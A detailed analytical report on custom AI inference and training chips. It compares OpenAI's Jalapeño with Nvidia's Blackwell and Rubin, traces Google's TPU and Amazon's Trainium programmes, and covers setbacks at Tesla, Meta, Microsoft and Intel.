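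They also checked accuracy, because running a model with lower-precision numbers can make it faster but less accurate. Jalapeño scored about the same as Nvidia's chips on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K is fairly easy for current models, so it would reveal a badly broken setup but might not reveal a small loss of quality.

### Per watt, per package or per die?

In OpenAI's results for DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño outperforms Nvidia's GB300 per kilowatt but not per package. Jalapeño produces 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt, compared with 11,781 for the GB300. Multiplying these figures by the chips' power ratings, 0.7 kilowatts for Jalapeño and 1.4 for the GB300, gives about 13,700 tokens per second for each Jalapeño package and 16,500 for each GB300 package. Each Jalapeño package therefore produces about 83% as many tokens per second as a GB300 package.

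A GB300 package is a larger object, though. SemiAnalysis describes Rubin as a dual-die chip, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Rubin CPX Amidst Chart-Topping Blackwell Ultra MLPerf Results* explains that the later Blackwell racks have the same number of packages and dies as Rubin racks. Jalapeño has one compute die. The ratios of Jalapeño's peak throughput to the GPU's are therefore:

| Model | Per kilowatt | Per package | Per compute die |
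|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 1.5 |

The first and last columns agree for the bottom two models because each of the GB300's two dies accounts for 700 watts, the same as Jalapeño's single die. The per-package column matters least to a buyer, who can install more packages if they are small and cheap. The scarce inputs are power, foundry capacity and HBM. Per gigabyte of HBM, Jalapeño's peak output is 1.1 times the GB300's on DeepSeek R1 and about equal on Kimi K2.5. If HBM supply limited how many chips OpenAI could get, Jalapeño would be worth much less to it than the headline figures suggest.

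Rated package power is also an imperfect measure because a data centre has to power the whole system. The 128 packages in a Jalapeño rack are rated at 90 kilowatts, little more than half of the 160 kilowatts that the two racks draw. Shan and colleagues say that total is similar to the draw of one GB300 rack, whose 72 packages are rated at 101 kilowatts. If the two totals are equal and throughput scales up to a full rack, Jalapeño's lead falls from 1.7 to about 1.5 on DeepSeek R1 and from 1.5 to about 1.4 on Kimi K2.5.

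The comparison also has an error in the other direction. OpenAI measured Jalapeño's sustained power at 550 watts or less during the tests, well below its rating. It did not publish the same measurement for the GPUs, which may also run below their ratings, so the size of this error is unknown.

### The comparison with Rubin

Rubin is the fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and taped out in October 2025, only a month before Jalapeño did.

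The Rubin figures that Shan and colleagues used come from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs. In July 2026 it published results for DeepSeek R1 with the same short prompts and answers. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that CoreWeave ran the tests on a pre-production rack, with speculative decoding and separate pools of GPUs for prefill and decode. SemiAnalysis had not verified the numbers.

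CoreWeave's chart shows Rubin producing ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200 at about 150 tokens per second per user, but it uses GB200 results from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with a GB300 rack running July 2026 software. They found that Rubin's lead was about twofold at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, about fourfold at 200, and 5.4 times at 300, where the GB300 could barely run.

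Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in these results, even without speculative decoding, and about as many per dollar. Together, these findings imply that a megawatt of Jalapeño costs more over its life than a megawatt of Rubin, probably because each Jalapeño die draws less power, so the same power supply feeds more dies and more memory. OpenAI has in effect spent more on hardware to get more output from each megawatt, which makes sense for a company short of electricity.

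Broadcom's margin is lower than Nvidia's, which also raises Jalapeño's performance per dollar. If the margins were equal, Jalapeño without speculative decoding would be somewhat behind Rubin on that measure. Speculative decoding should help, but OpenAI hasn't yet shown by how much.

A rough cross-check suggests that Jalapeño's lead in performance per watt is safer at high speeds than at low ones. At full throughput, it had 1.7 times the GB300's performance per watt on DeepSeek R1. Rubin had about two times the GB300's at the slow end, which would put it slightly ahead of Jalapeño. But the two ratios come from tests that count tokens and power differently, so Jalapeño could easily be ahead instead. At the fast end, Jalapeño reached 700 tokens per second for a single user, while Ibarra and colleagues give no Rubin figure above 350.

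Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's software having progressed faster during the first months with working chips. They do not think Nvidia's hardware is worse, and they expect both systems to improve.

In August, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reported that Rubin delivered up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on AgentX, SemiAnalysis's test of long coding sessions, though SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the measurements. In November, Nvidia (2026) published provisional MLPerf Endpoints results for three newer open models, in which Rubin delivered 5 to 10 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt. In that benchmark's coding sessions, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

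Rubin's advantage over the GB300 ranges from two times on short requests at moderate speed to 30 times in Nvidia's best case on long ones. Jalapeño's results against the GB300 cover only short requests. On a test like AgentX, Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell might also grow, or Jalapeño might fall well behind Rubin.

### How far to trust the results

OpenAI supplied all of the Jalapeño numbers. SemiAnalysis watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed them, but did not run the full set of tests itself. The results are much better evidence than a company's slide, because the benchmark is public and outsiders saw it run, but weaker than SemiAnalysis's daily tests of Nvidia and AMD machines, where it chooses the models and settings and can look for weak spots.

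The most serious gap is the lack of agent tests. Quilici and colleagues say that long sessions with many turns now dominate production inference, and in AgentX more than 95% of the prompt tokens are already in a KV cache from earlier turns. A single exchange with 8,000 fresh tokens does not show how well a system stores and retrieves those caches. Jalapeño's large memory bandwidth should help with long contexts, but its design depends on each cache being in the right slice of memory, which is harder to arrange when sessions keep stopping and starting.

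The models were also getting old. Nvidia and AMD had already published AgentX results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Shan and colleagues point out that larger and newer models are harder to get running well on a new chip. OpenAI says its advantage was even bigger on its own frontier models. This is plausible, since it designed the chip with them in mind, but it gave no figures, so the claim is weak evidence.

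Other facts suggest that the published results understate the chip's eventual performance. The results all come from the A0 stepping. If B0's expected gain of 25% per watt carried over fully, the peak lead over Blackwell would grow from 1.5–1.9 times to about 1.9–2.4 times. OpenAI's engineers also plan to raise the clock speed from 1.7 to 1.8 gigahertz, and the software was only a few months old.

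Jalapeño very likely beats Blackwell per watt on short requests, and it is fairly likely to beat Rubin when users want fast answers. It is unclear whether it beats Rubin on agentic work.

### From the lab to customers

Broadcom said in June that Microsoft and other partners would have the first chips in commercial use by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). But *Meet Jalapeño* (Hertz, 2026) reported that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described the late-2026 stage as small prototype development and expected full output only in the first half of 2028. In August OpenAI told Axios to expect a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. It was also collecting reliability data with data-centre partners and planned to continue through January.

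After first using Jalapeño in production, OpenAI aims to deploy 100 megawatts of the chips. At 160 kilowatts per pair of racks, that is about 625 pairs, or 80,000 chips, and 1% of the 10 gigawatts in the Broadcom agreement. By the time Jalapeño is available in large numbers, Nvidia will have had more than a year to improve the software on customers' Rubin systems.

Jalapeño is only for OpenAI's own use. Richard Ho, OpenAI's hardware head, said in Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) that the company needs so many that he cannot imagine when it could sell any. A month later, OpenAI did not rule out a broader rollout but expected to be busy for a long time, according to *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use* (Roach, 2026).

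OpenAI will keep buying from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, partly because it needs other chips for training. TechInsights expects it to put new and heavily used models on Jalapeño, where the savings are largest, and to leave older ones on their current hardware, since business customers build products around a particular model and want it to stay available. TechInsights also thinks the chip gives OpenAI more leverage in price negotiations with Nvidia, which could be valuable even if Jalapeño only matches Rubin.

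OpenAI is already deep into developing a second generation of the chip and has started to plan a third. These chips will eventually have to compete with Feynman, the architecture Nvidia plans after Rubin. Ibarra and colleagues note that the transition from Blackwell to Rubin was easy because Rubin can run kernels written for Blackwell, but that programmers will have to rewrite many of them for Feynman. Nvidia's usual head start in software could therefore be smaller in that generation. To benefit, OpenAI would need its second or third chip in volume production by then.

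## What have Google and Amazon gained from their long-running chip programmes?

Google and Amazon have mainly gained cheaper computing. In the first outside tests of their current chips on InferenceX, published in autumn 2026, both chips produced tokens for less money than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in many settings. Each company took about ten years to get that far, and both now depend on the same outside customer, Anthropic.

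### A chip for voice search

Google developed the TPU after its engineers worked out in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres to run its speech-recognition neural networks. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, also mentions language translation as an early motive. Google designed, verified, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months and had it running by 2015.

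*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), by Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google, compares Google's first TPU with an Intel Haswell server processor and one die of Nvidia's K80 GPU. The team ran six neural networks, representing 95% of Google's inference demand, on each chip. On average the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two and performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. All three chips are long obsolete, so these results are now of historical interest.

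Much of the gap came from number formats, since the TPU calculated with 8-bit integers and the K80 had no fast way to do that. Response time also mattered. One of the networks had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which limited the K80 to 16 requests at a time and 37% of its full throughput, while the TPU reached 80%. Under that deadline the TPU handled about 17 times as many requests as the GPU die, but without it the ratio would have been about 8. Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell also grows when users need fast answers.

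Such a large gap was possible because Nvidia had not yet adapted its GPUs to neural networks. Nvidia added Tensor Cores two years after Google deployed the TPU.

### Eight generations

The first TPU could only run finished models. Google added training with the second generation in 2017, and has since enlarged the groups of chips that can work together:

| Generation | Year | Most chips in one group | Main change |
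|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2015 | – | Inference only |
| v2 | 2017 | 256 | Training |
| v3 | 2018 | 1,024 | Liquid cooling |
| v4 | 2021 | 4,096 | Optical switches between racks |
| v5p | 2023 | 8,960 | More memory and arithmetic |
| v6e (Trillium) | 2024 | 256 | 256 × 256 array |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | 9,216 | Native 8-bit floating point, direct sales |
| 8t | 2026 | 9,600 | Training design, native 4-bit |
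| 8i | 2026 | 1,152 | Inference design, native 4-bit |

Google split its eighth-generation TPU into two designs, the first time it had done so. The training chip, 8t, can do 12.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and reads its memory at 6.5 terabytes per second (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). The inference chip, 8i, does 10.1 quadrillion operations and reads 8.6 terabytes per second, so it has about 1.6 times as much memory bandwidth per operation as 8t. That suits decode, as does its SRAM, which is three times as large as Ironwood's to hold more of the KV cache on the chip.

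Google says the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar, and the 8i up to 1.8 times its inference performance per dollar. Nobody outside Google has tested either figure. In November Google added two more systems to the generation: the 8i Max, with twice the 8i's computing power and memory bandwidth, and the 8tx, for confidential inference. In the middle of that month, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed all four as coming soon, so Ironwood is the newest TPU that ordinary customers can rent.

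Google still doesn't do all of the design work itself. MediaTek has joined Broadcom as a design partner for its eighth-generation TPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy*.

### Connecting 9,000 chips without a central switch

Google's TPUs mostly connect through direct links to neighbouring chips, so messages pass from chip to chip, whereas Nvidia's racks use switch chips.

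The second and third generations used a flat grid in which each chip had four neighbours. Since the fourth generation, Google's largest systems have used a three-dimensional grid with six neighbours per chip. The ends of each row are joined to make a ring, and a grid with rings in every direction is called a torus. In a ring of 16 chips, the farthest chip is 8 hops away instead of 15. For a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, or 1,024 in total, the longest route is

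8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

The basic block is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, which fills one rack. Ironwood's full group has 144 of these cubes. Google joins them with optical circuit switches, in which small mirrors steer beams of light from one fibre to another. These switches set up fixed paths, whereas Nvidia's route each message individually. Google can change the paths in seconds to bypass a broken chip.

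This network suits training, in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours in a regular pattern. It was a large advantage before Nvidia's 72-GPU racks appeared. The links between eight-GPU servers were slow, so developers had to split a model too big for one server into groups of layers, while a TPU group could spread each layer across thousands of chips.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run on a torus, since any chip may need to reach any other to find the right expert. Google therefore gave the 8i a different layout, called Boardfly. Four chips on a board connect directly to each other, eight boards form a fully connected group, and optical links join up to 36 groups. This cuts the longest route in a 1,024-chip system from 16 hops to 7. Gupta and Mugazambi report up to 50% lower latency on communication-heavy work.

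### Ironwood against Blackwell

Ironwood and Nvidia's B200 have nearly identical specifications. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* lists about 4.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and 192 gigabytes of memory for both. They also performed similarly in the first outside inference test. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan ran Qwen3.5, Alibaba's open 397-billion-parameter model, on both chips with 8-bit numbers and the usual InferenceX prompts (*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, 2026).

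At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood produced 9,364 tokens per second per chip, 5% more than the B200's 8,903. But it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the newer B300. Almost all of this advantage comes from price. The published ratios imply that an outside buyer pays about $1.21 an hour to own and run an Ironwood chip, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300.

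At 100 tokens per second per user, the Ironwood TPU costs $0.181 per million tokens, compared with $0.222 for the B200 and $0.276 for the B300. The hourly costs imply that Ironwood produces about 14% fewer tokens than the B200 at this speed, but it is cheaper per token because it costs 30% less per hour to run. Google itself pays only $1.03 an hour, which raises Ironwood's lead over the B200 at the slow end of the speed range from 50% to 77%.

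These results have several limits, and most of them favour the TPU:

- Ironwood has no native 4-bit arithmetic. When the Nvidia chips run in 4 bits, which may slightly reduce the quality of the answers, they are cheaper than Ironwood.
- Neither side used speculative decoding or separate pools of chips for prefill and decode. A GB300 rack with separate pools beats Ironwood by about 30% per dollar at middling response times. That comparison uses Google's internal cost, so an outside buyer would face a gap closer to 50%.
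- At the setting where Ironwood led by 50%, users waited 5.4 seconds on average for the first token, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.
- The test covers one model, and Google chose it.

The choice of model matters because some models can't fill Ironwood's 256 × 256 array during attention. Attention splits its work among "heads", each handling a slice of the data of a fixed width. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that a model with heads 128 numbers wide can use at most half of the array during attention, and one with heads 64 wide at most a quarter. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has heads 64 wide. Google's programmers can pack the data more efficiently, but they have to write new kernels for each model that doesn't fit before it runs as well as on a GPU, so it is understandable that they began with one that does.

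The software may also improve a lot. In one test, changing how the KV cache is laid out in memory raised throughput by 16.5% alone. Google's own services have used separate prefill and decode pools for years, and Google is now adapting that software for customers. SemiAnalysis expects Ironwood to match GB300 racks once that work is finished. The forecast is reasonable, but Nvidia's software will keep improving too.

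Outsiders have also struggled with the programming tools. Most AI researchers write in PyTorch, while Google's tools developed around its own framework, JAX. Google tried two ways of translating PyTorch code for the TPU before it built TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch programs use a TPU as an ordinary device. TorchTPU was still in private beta in early September.

MLPerf measures speed and doesn't report prices, so it provides little evidence about cost. No public test has yet measured a TPU on long agent sessions.

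### Amazon's slower start

Amazon bought the Israeli start-up Annapurna Labs in 2015 for a reported $350 million. Annapurna first made networking chips and general-purpose processors for Amazon's cloud, AWS, then an inference chip called Inferentia. The first Trainium chip went on sale in 2022, but few customers wanted it. According to an internal Amazon document that Business Insider reported on in 2024, customers used Trainium about 0.5% as much as Nvidia's GPUs in 2023.

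Software was a big part of the problem. Chen and Patel (2026) explain in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Trainium was long better suited to inference than to research. An inference team runs a few models for months, so it has time to tune each one by hand. Researchers constantly try new model designs and need almost every PyTorch function to work. Until recently, they had to restructure their programs for Trainium. Amazon now offers standard PyTorch, and Chen and Patel liked the experience after a few weeks with Trainium3 racks. However, they hit several bugs and judged the software nowhere near as mature as Nvidia's.

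Trainium2 followed in late 2024 and Trainium3 in December 2025. Trainium3 does about 2.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half as many as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*. Amazon makes up for this by putting 144 chips in a rack, twice the number of packages in Nvidia's GB300 rack, so the two racks do about the same number of operations per second. The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* reports that Amazon developed the chip with Anthropic.

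### Is Trainium 40% cheaper?

Amazon's best-known claim dates from Trainium2's launch, when it advertised 30–40% better price-performance than its own rental servers with Nvidia's H200 GPUs. This figure is weaker than it sounds because Amazon sets both rental prices and could create much of the advantage by charging less for Trainium. The H200 also belonged to the Hopper generation, which Blackwell was about to replace. In his April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Jensen Huang complained that Amazon repeated the 40% figure all the time without demonstrating it.

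The first real evidence came on 27 November 2026. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) ran Trainium3 on AgentX, the test that replays long coding sessions. At every speed per user they tested, it delivered more per dollar than every other accelerator in the comparison except Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Its main weakness was the wait for the first token. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports a 4% lead over the GB300 rack and up to 2.28 times its performance per dollar. The larger figure is a best case, so most operators should probably expect much less.

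This is better evidence than Google has for Ironwood, because AgentX is closer to real use and both chips ran in 4-bit, Nvidia's strongest format. It shows that Trainium can be cheaper than the GPU generation it was launched against, though Trainium loses to Rubin. It doesn't confirm the 40% figure, which concerned an older chip and an older GPU.

Trainium3's advantage also comes partly from its design. Chen and colleagues found that it can use its full memory bandwidth even when it fetches data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs cannot do. Amazon's engineers helped them validate these experiments, but the benchmark code is public.

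Amazon has since announced Trainium3SR. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes it as an SRAM-based chip for fast decode, like those from Groq and Cerebras, and reports that Amazon will start selling Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027. Annapurna's accounts have been separate from AWS's since a reorganisation in December 2025.

### Who uses the chips?

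Google is the TPU's original customer. It trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs and runs Search, Photos and Maps on them.

Anthropic is the largest outside customer of both programmes. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic is buying more than 400,000 of these chips and renting more than 600,000 from Google's cloud. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* puts the price of the purchased chips at about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed a further deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs.

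Amazon said in October 2025 that it had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running in a cluster for Anthropic, which expected to use more than a million by the end of the year. Anthropic uses TPUs mainly for training but also for some inference. It uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to answer customers' requests and for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones.

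### Is the growth "100% Anthropic"?

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic accounted for 100% of the growth in both TPU and Trainium. He also said neither chip would appear on InferenceX.

Huang's statement about the benchmark was correct in April, when neither chip was on it. Ironwood was added in September and Trainium3 in November, and both beat Blackwell on cost in at least part of the range. Huang also said that no platform had better performance per dollar than Nvidia's. The Trainium3 result contradicts this for Blackwell, the generation Nvidia was selling at the time, but not for Rubin.

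Huang's claim about Anthropic is wrong for TPUs as a whole because it leaves out Google's own use. SemiAnalysis expects Anthropic to overtake Google DeepMind as the biggest user of TPUs by 2029, which implies that DeepMind uses more today. Huang is closer to the truth about sales to outsiders. Vahdat counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including trading firms, retailers and universities, and some now put TPUs in their own data centres. Google Cloud says the trading firm Citadel Securities runs workloads two to four times faster at 30% lower cost, though it doesn't name the hardware it is comparing with. SemiAnalysis has also listed Meta, xAI and the AI lab SSI as customers. But Google has not published how many chips any of them use, and a hundred customers with a few thousand chips each would still have fewer in total than Anthropic has ordered.

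The claim holds up best for Trainium. The clearest newer example is Uber, which began a training pilot on Trainium3 in April 2026, according to Spheron's *AWS Trainium 3 vs NVIDIA H200 and B200* (2026). A pilot is very small compared with a million chips. Huang also says most of the Nvidia GPUs in AWS serve outside customers, which suggests that Amazon's customers still mostly pick Nvidia when they have a choice.

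The early investments that Huang credits with winning Anthropic over don't explain why it still buys the chips. By April 2026 Nvidia had reportedly agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. That could have led Anthropic to shift its orders to GPUs, but it ordered several gigawatts of TPUs instead. The order is only moderate evidence that Anthropic prefers TPUs, because computing power is so scarce that it may be buying everything it can get.

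### How many generations did it take?

Google's first TPU was doing useful work within months of its arrival because Google had a large workload waiting and controlled the software that ran on the chip. Training came later, with the second generation, and by 2022 Google was training its largest language model, PaLM, on the fourth. Selling the chip to outside customers for inference took until the seventh generation, mostly because they needed software that Google's own engineers had never needed.

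Amazon had no such workload of its own, so it had to sell the first Trainium to cloud customers whose code already ran on Nvidia, and it failed to win them over. The second succeeded nine years after Amazon bought Annapurna, once Anthropic was willing to write software for it. The third was the first to beat a current GPU in a public test.

OpenAI's position is more like Google's in 2015 than Amazon's in 2022. It has an enormous inference workload and writes its own kernels, so its first chip, Jalapeño, could plausibly carry a large share of that work. But Google's first TPU had to beat a GPU that Nvidia had not designed for neural networks, whereas Jalapeño has to beat Rubin, which Nvidia did design for them.

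## Why were other chip programmes delayed, dropped or sold?

Google, Amazon and OpenAI are the favourable cases. Tesla shut down its training-chip project in 2025 and restarted it five months later. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of chips but cancelled its most ambitious design, Microsoft's second chip arrived late, and Intel got little from the two AI chip start-ups it bought. Among the independent start-ups, Graphcore reportedly sold for less than its investors had put in, while Groq and Cerebras each signed a deal worth $10 billion or more after years of modest sales. No single cause explains all of these outcomes, but the programmes that did best usually had a large user committed to running its own models on the chip.

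### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla designed Dojo to train the neural networks behind its driver-assistance software on video from its cars. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, first talked about the project in 2019 and formally announced it in 2021. *Tesla’s push into supercomputers, potentially worth $500 billion in added market value* (Ludlow and Gurman, 2023) reported that Musk planned to spend more than $1 billion on it by the end of 2024.

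Tesla's unusual design packed 25 of its D1 chips into a tile about 20 centimetres across that drew 15 kilowatts. This kept the chips close together but made it hard to supply them with data, because the D1 had no connection to HBM. In an early version the chips used only 4% of their capacity, according to xpu.pub's *Tesla Dojo Loses Mojo*. Tesla then designed a second chip to link the tiles to HBM and to an Ethernet network.

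Tesla began producing Dojo in July 2023, a year later than it had first promised. It aimed for 100 exaflops (100 quintillion operations per second) by the end of 2024. Byrne's *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* equated that to more than 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. A full Dojo system provided 1.1 exaflops, so Tesla needed about 90 of them. It deployed only a small number, and in January 2024 Musk called the project a long shot. Tesla kept buying Nvidia's GPUs throughout.

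Ganesh Venkataramanan, who had led Dojo for five years, left in November 2023, and Peter Bannon took over. In August 2025 Musk shut Dojo down, about a month after its second-generation chip entered production. About 20 engineers had recently left for DensityAI, a start-up that Venkataramanan founded, and Bannon was leaving too, according to The Star's *Tesla disbands dojo supercomputer team, unwinding key AI effort* (2025). Tesla moved the rest of the team to other computing projects.

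Musk said he closed Dojo because Tesla should not split its effort between two chip designs. According to The Decoder's *Tesla has shut down its Dojo supercomputer project*, he said the company's next car and robot chips, AI5 and AI6, would be excellent for inference and "at least pretty good for training". Electrek's *Elon Musk confirms he killed Tesla Dojo, but his reason raises eyebrows* (2025) doubts this explanation, because Bannon ran AI6 as well as Dojo and it would be odd for Musk to lose him just as AI6 was proving so good. Electrek thinks the departures crippled Dojo and that Musk presented the shutdown as a plan.

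The timing partly supports Musk's explanation. On an earnings call on 23 July, about two weeks before the shutdown became public, he suggested making Dojo 3 and AI6 "basically the same chip", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Reacts To Report Tesla Is Pulling Plug On Dojo Supercomputer*. But the engineers may already have been leaving by then, so both explanations are probably partly true.

xpu.pub blames the breadth of the project. Tesla designed its own processor core, packaging and network protocol, and wanted the machine to train humanoid robots as well as cars. The article argues that a simpler system, built only for driver assistance, could have beaten off-the-shelf GPUs per watt and per dollar. Nobody can check that claim, but the 4% figure does suggest that Tesla had taken on too many new things at once.

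Musk revived Dojo in January 2026, this time for computers in space (Jacobs, 2026, *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown, pivots to "space-based AI compute"*). In November, Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* reported that Dojo 3 would replace the old SRAM-centred design with several smaller dies and stacked HBM, which is closer to how other companies build accelerators. Tesla gave no date, manufacturing process or performance figure for Dojo 3, according to ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026). In the meantime, Tesla plans to use AI5 first in its robots and training clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw Computing Power*.

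### Meta's MTIA

Meta started designing chips in 2020, mainly to cut the cost of its recommendation models, which choose the posts and adverts each user sees. It cancelled its first attempt, an inference chip, after the chip failed a small test deployment, and in 2022 ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead, according to Interaksyon's *Meta begins testing its first in-house AI training chip* (2025). Data Center Dynamics' *Meta begins testing in-house AI training chips* adds that the chip had missed internal targets. Meta was also moving its AI work from ordinary processors to GPUs at the time, which forced it to redesign its data centres and cancel several other projects.

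In May 2023 Meta presented a chip called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator). According to The Star's *Meta announces AI training and inference chip project* (2023), Meta admitted that the chip had performed poorly on complex models but said it ran simple and medium-sized ones more efficiently than competitors' chips. Meta kept to the work that suited the chip, and in 2024 it began using MTIA to run recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips in production. In April 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company was rolling out more than a gigawatt of them, ten times OpenAI's first deployment goal for Jalapeño.

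MTIA has therefore succeeded at the job Meta first designed it for. Meta ran into trouble when it tried to extend MTIA to large language models, and most of that trouble involves Rivos, a start-up founded by former Apple engineers. Meta bought Rivos in 2025 for more than $2.5 billion, according to *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article. Rivos had not yet mass-produced a chip and had about 450 employees, so Meta paid at least $5.5 million per employee.

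Meta wanted Rivos partly because it was already licensing some of the company's technology, including a processor core that programmers could use much as they use Nvidia's GPUs. It also wanted engineers who do physical design, a stage it had left to Broadcom. Ma and colleagues estimate that Meta could have built such a team for perhaps $100 million a year, so the purchase price would have paid for 25 years of that team. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a team hired from scratch takes years to become productive and Meta also got the technology. But Meta wanted only the accelerator group, and the founders insisted on selling the whole company.

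Meta planned to use Rivos's technology in Olympus, a chip for training its largest models, but cancelled the chip early in 2026. Ma and colleagues say its packaging and system design were too aggressive and its software was far from ready. Meta replaced it with Phoebe, a chip for smaller training jobs. The Information's *Meta Bought Rivos to Accelerate Its AI Chip Push. It Isn’t Working* (June 2026) reported that Phoebe's tape-out had slipped from the first quarter of 2027 to the second. Six weeks later, Ma and colleagues put it in 2028. Either the schedule slipped again in those six weeks or one of the reports is wrong.

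In May 2026 Meta laid off about 125 of the Rivos engineers, including some who were working on Phoebe. One of the four Rivos founders also left. The Information spoke to 11 current and former employees, who described long fights between the two groups over whose technology to use. Some of the employees had waited about three months for meaningful work.

Both articles blame Meta's management system. Meta reviews its staff every six months and, according to Ma and colleagues, cuts the lowest-rated 10–15% each time. This rewards projects that show results quickly, while a chip takes years. The account is plausible, but it comes largely from people who were unhappy or had left, and SemiAnalysis writes about Meta in very strong terms. A Meta spokesperson told The Information that the chip programme was going well and that the roadmap had to change because AI models keep changing.

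Meta now aims to release a new inference chip roughly every six months, reusing the same racks and many of the same component dies. It says that chips often reach production two years after design begins, when the workload may have changed, and that smaller, more frequent updates reduce this risk. The MTIA 450 and 500, due in 2027, have two and three times the memory bandwidth of the MTIA 400, respectively. xpu.pub (2026) compared Meta's plan for four chips in two years to Intel's old promise of five manufacturing generations in four years.

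The plan seems to be roughly on schedule so far. *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (The News International, 2026) reported that a chip code-named Iris had passed six weeks of testing without major problems and would enter production in September. In September, *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (The News International, 2026) reported that Meta was testing Arke, its name for the MTIA 450. Meta calls the MTIA 400 competitive with leading commercial products, but it has published no benchmark that outsiders could check. It also rents chips from Google and Amazon, and in February 2026 it agreed to buy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips.

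### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft announced Maia 100 in November 2023 as a chip for running AI services in its Azure cloud, including models from OpenAI. Its budget and team size are not public. Microsoft had done much of the design work before ChatGPT made language models the main workload, and it never reported using the chip on a large scale.

In June 2025 Reuters relayed a report that the next chip, code-named Braga, would be at least six months late, moving mass production from 2025 to 2026. The reported causes were unexpected design changes, too few staff and high turnover. According to the same report, Braga was expected to perform well below Nvidia's Blackwell.

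Microsoft launched Maia 200, which appears to be the same chip, in January 2026. Microsoft said the chip delivered 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware the company was then using. It published a comparison with Amazon's and Google's chips but not Nvidia's. Maia 200 can perform about 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, reads its memory at 7 terabytes per second and uses 750 watts. Jalapeño, which has newer memory, reads it more than twice as fast and uses slightly less power. In August 2026 Shan and colleagues still listed Microsoft among the companies whose chip programmes were failing to get started.

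### Intel's two purchases

Intel missed the start of the AI boom and tried to catch up by buying start-ups. In August 2016 it bought Nervana, which was designing a training chip, for a reported $350 million or more. It unveiled the finished Nervana chips in November 2019. A month later it bought Habana Labs, an Israeli start-up with a competing design and working products, for about $2 billion. By early February 2020 Intel had stopped developing the Nervana training chip in favour of Habana's design, a decision it said it had made with input from customers.

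Habana's Gaudi chips did reach the market. Amazon rented them out from 2021, and Intel launched the third generation in 2024 but missed its sales target of $500 million for that year. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, blamed the changeover from the second generation to the third and the difficulty of the software. In January 2025 Intel decided not to sell Falcon Shores, the planned successor, which was to combine Gaudi's technology with Intel's GPUs. The next data-centre AI chip it announced, Crescent Island, is a GPU.

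Intel was partly responsible for Gaudi's software problem. Customers who wrote code for Gaudi knew that Intel also had a GPU line and might choose between the two, as it had between Nervana and Habana.

### The independent start-ups

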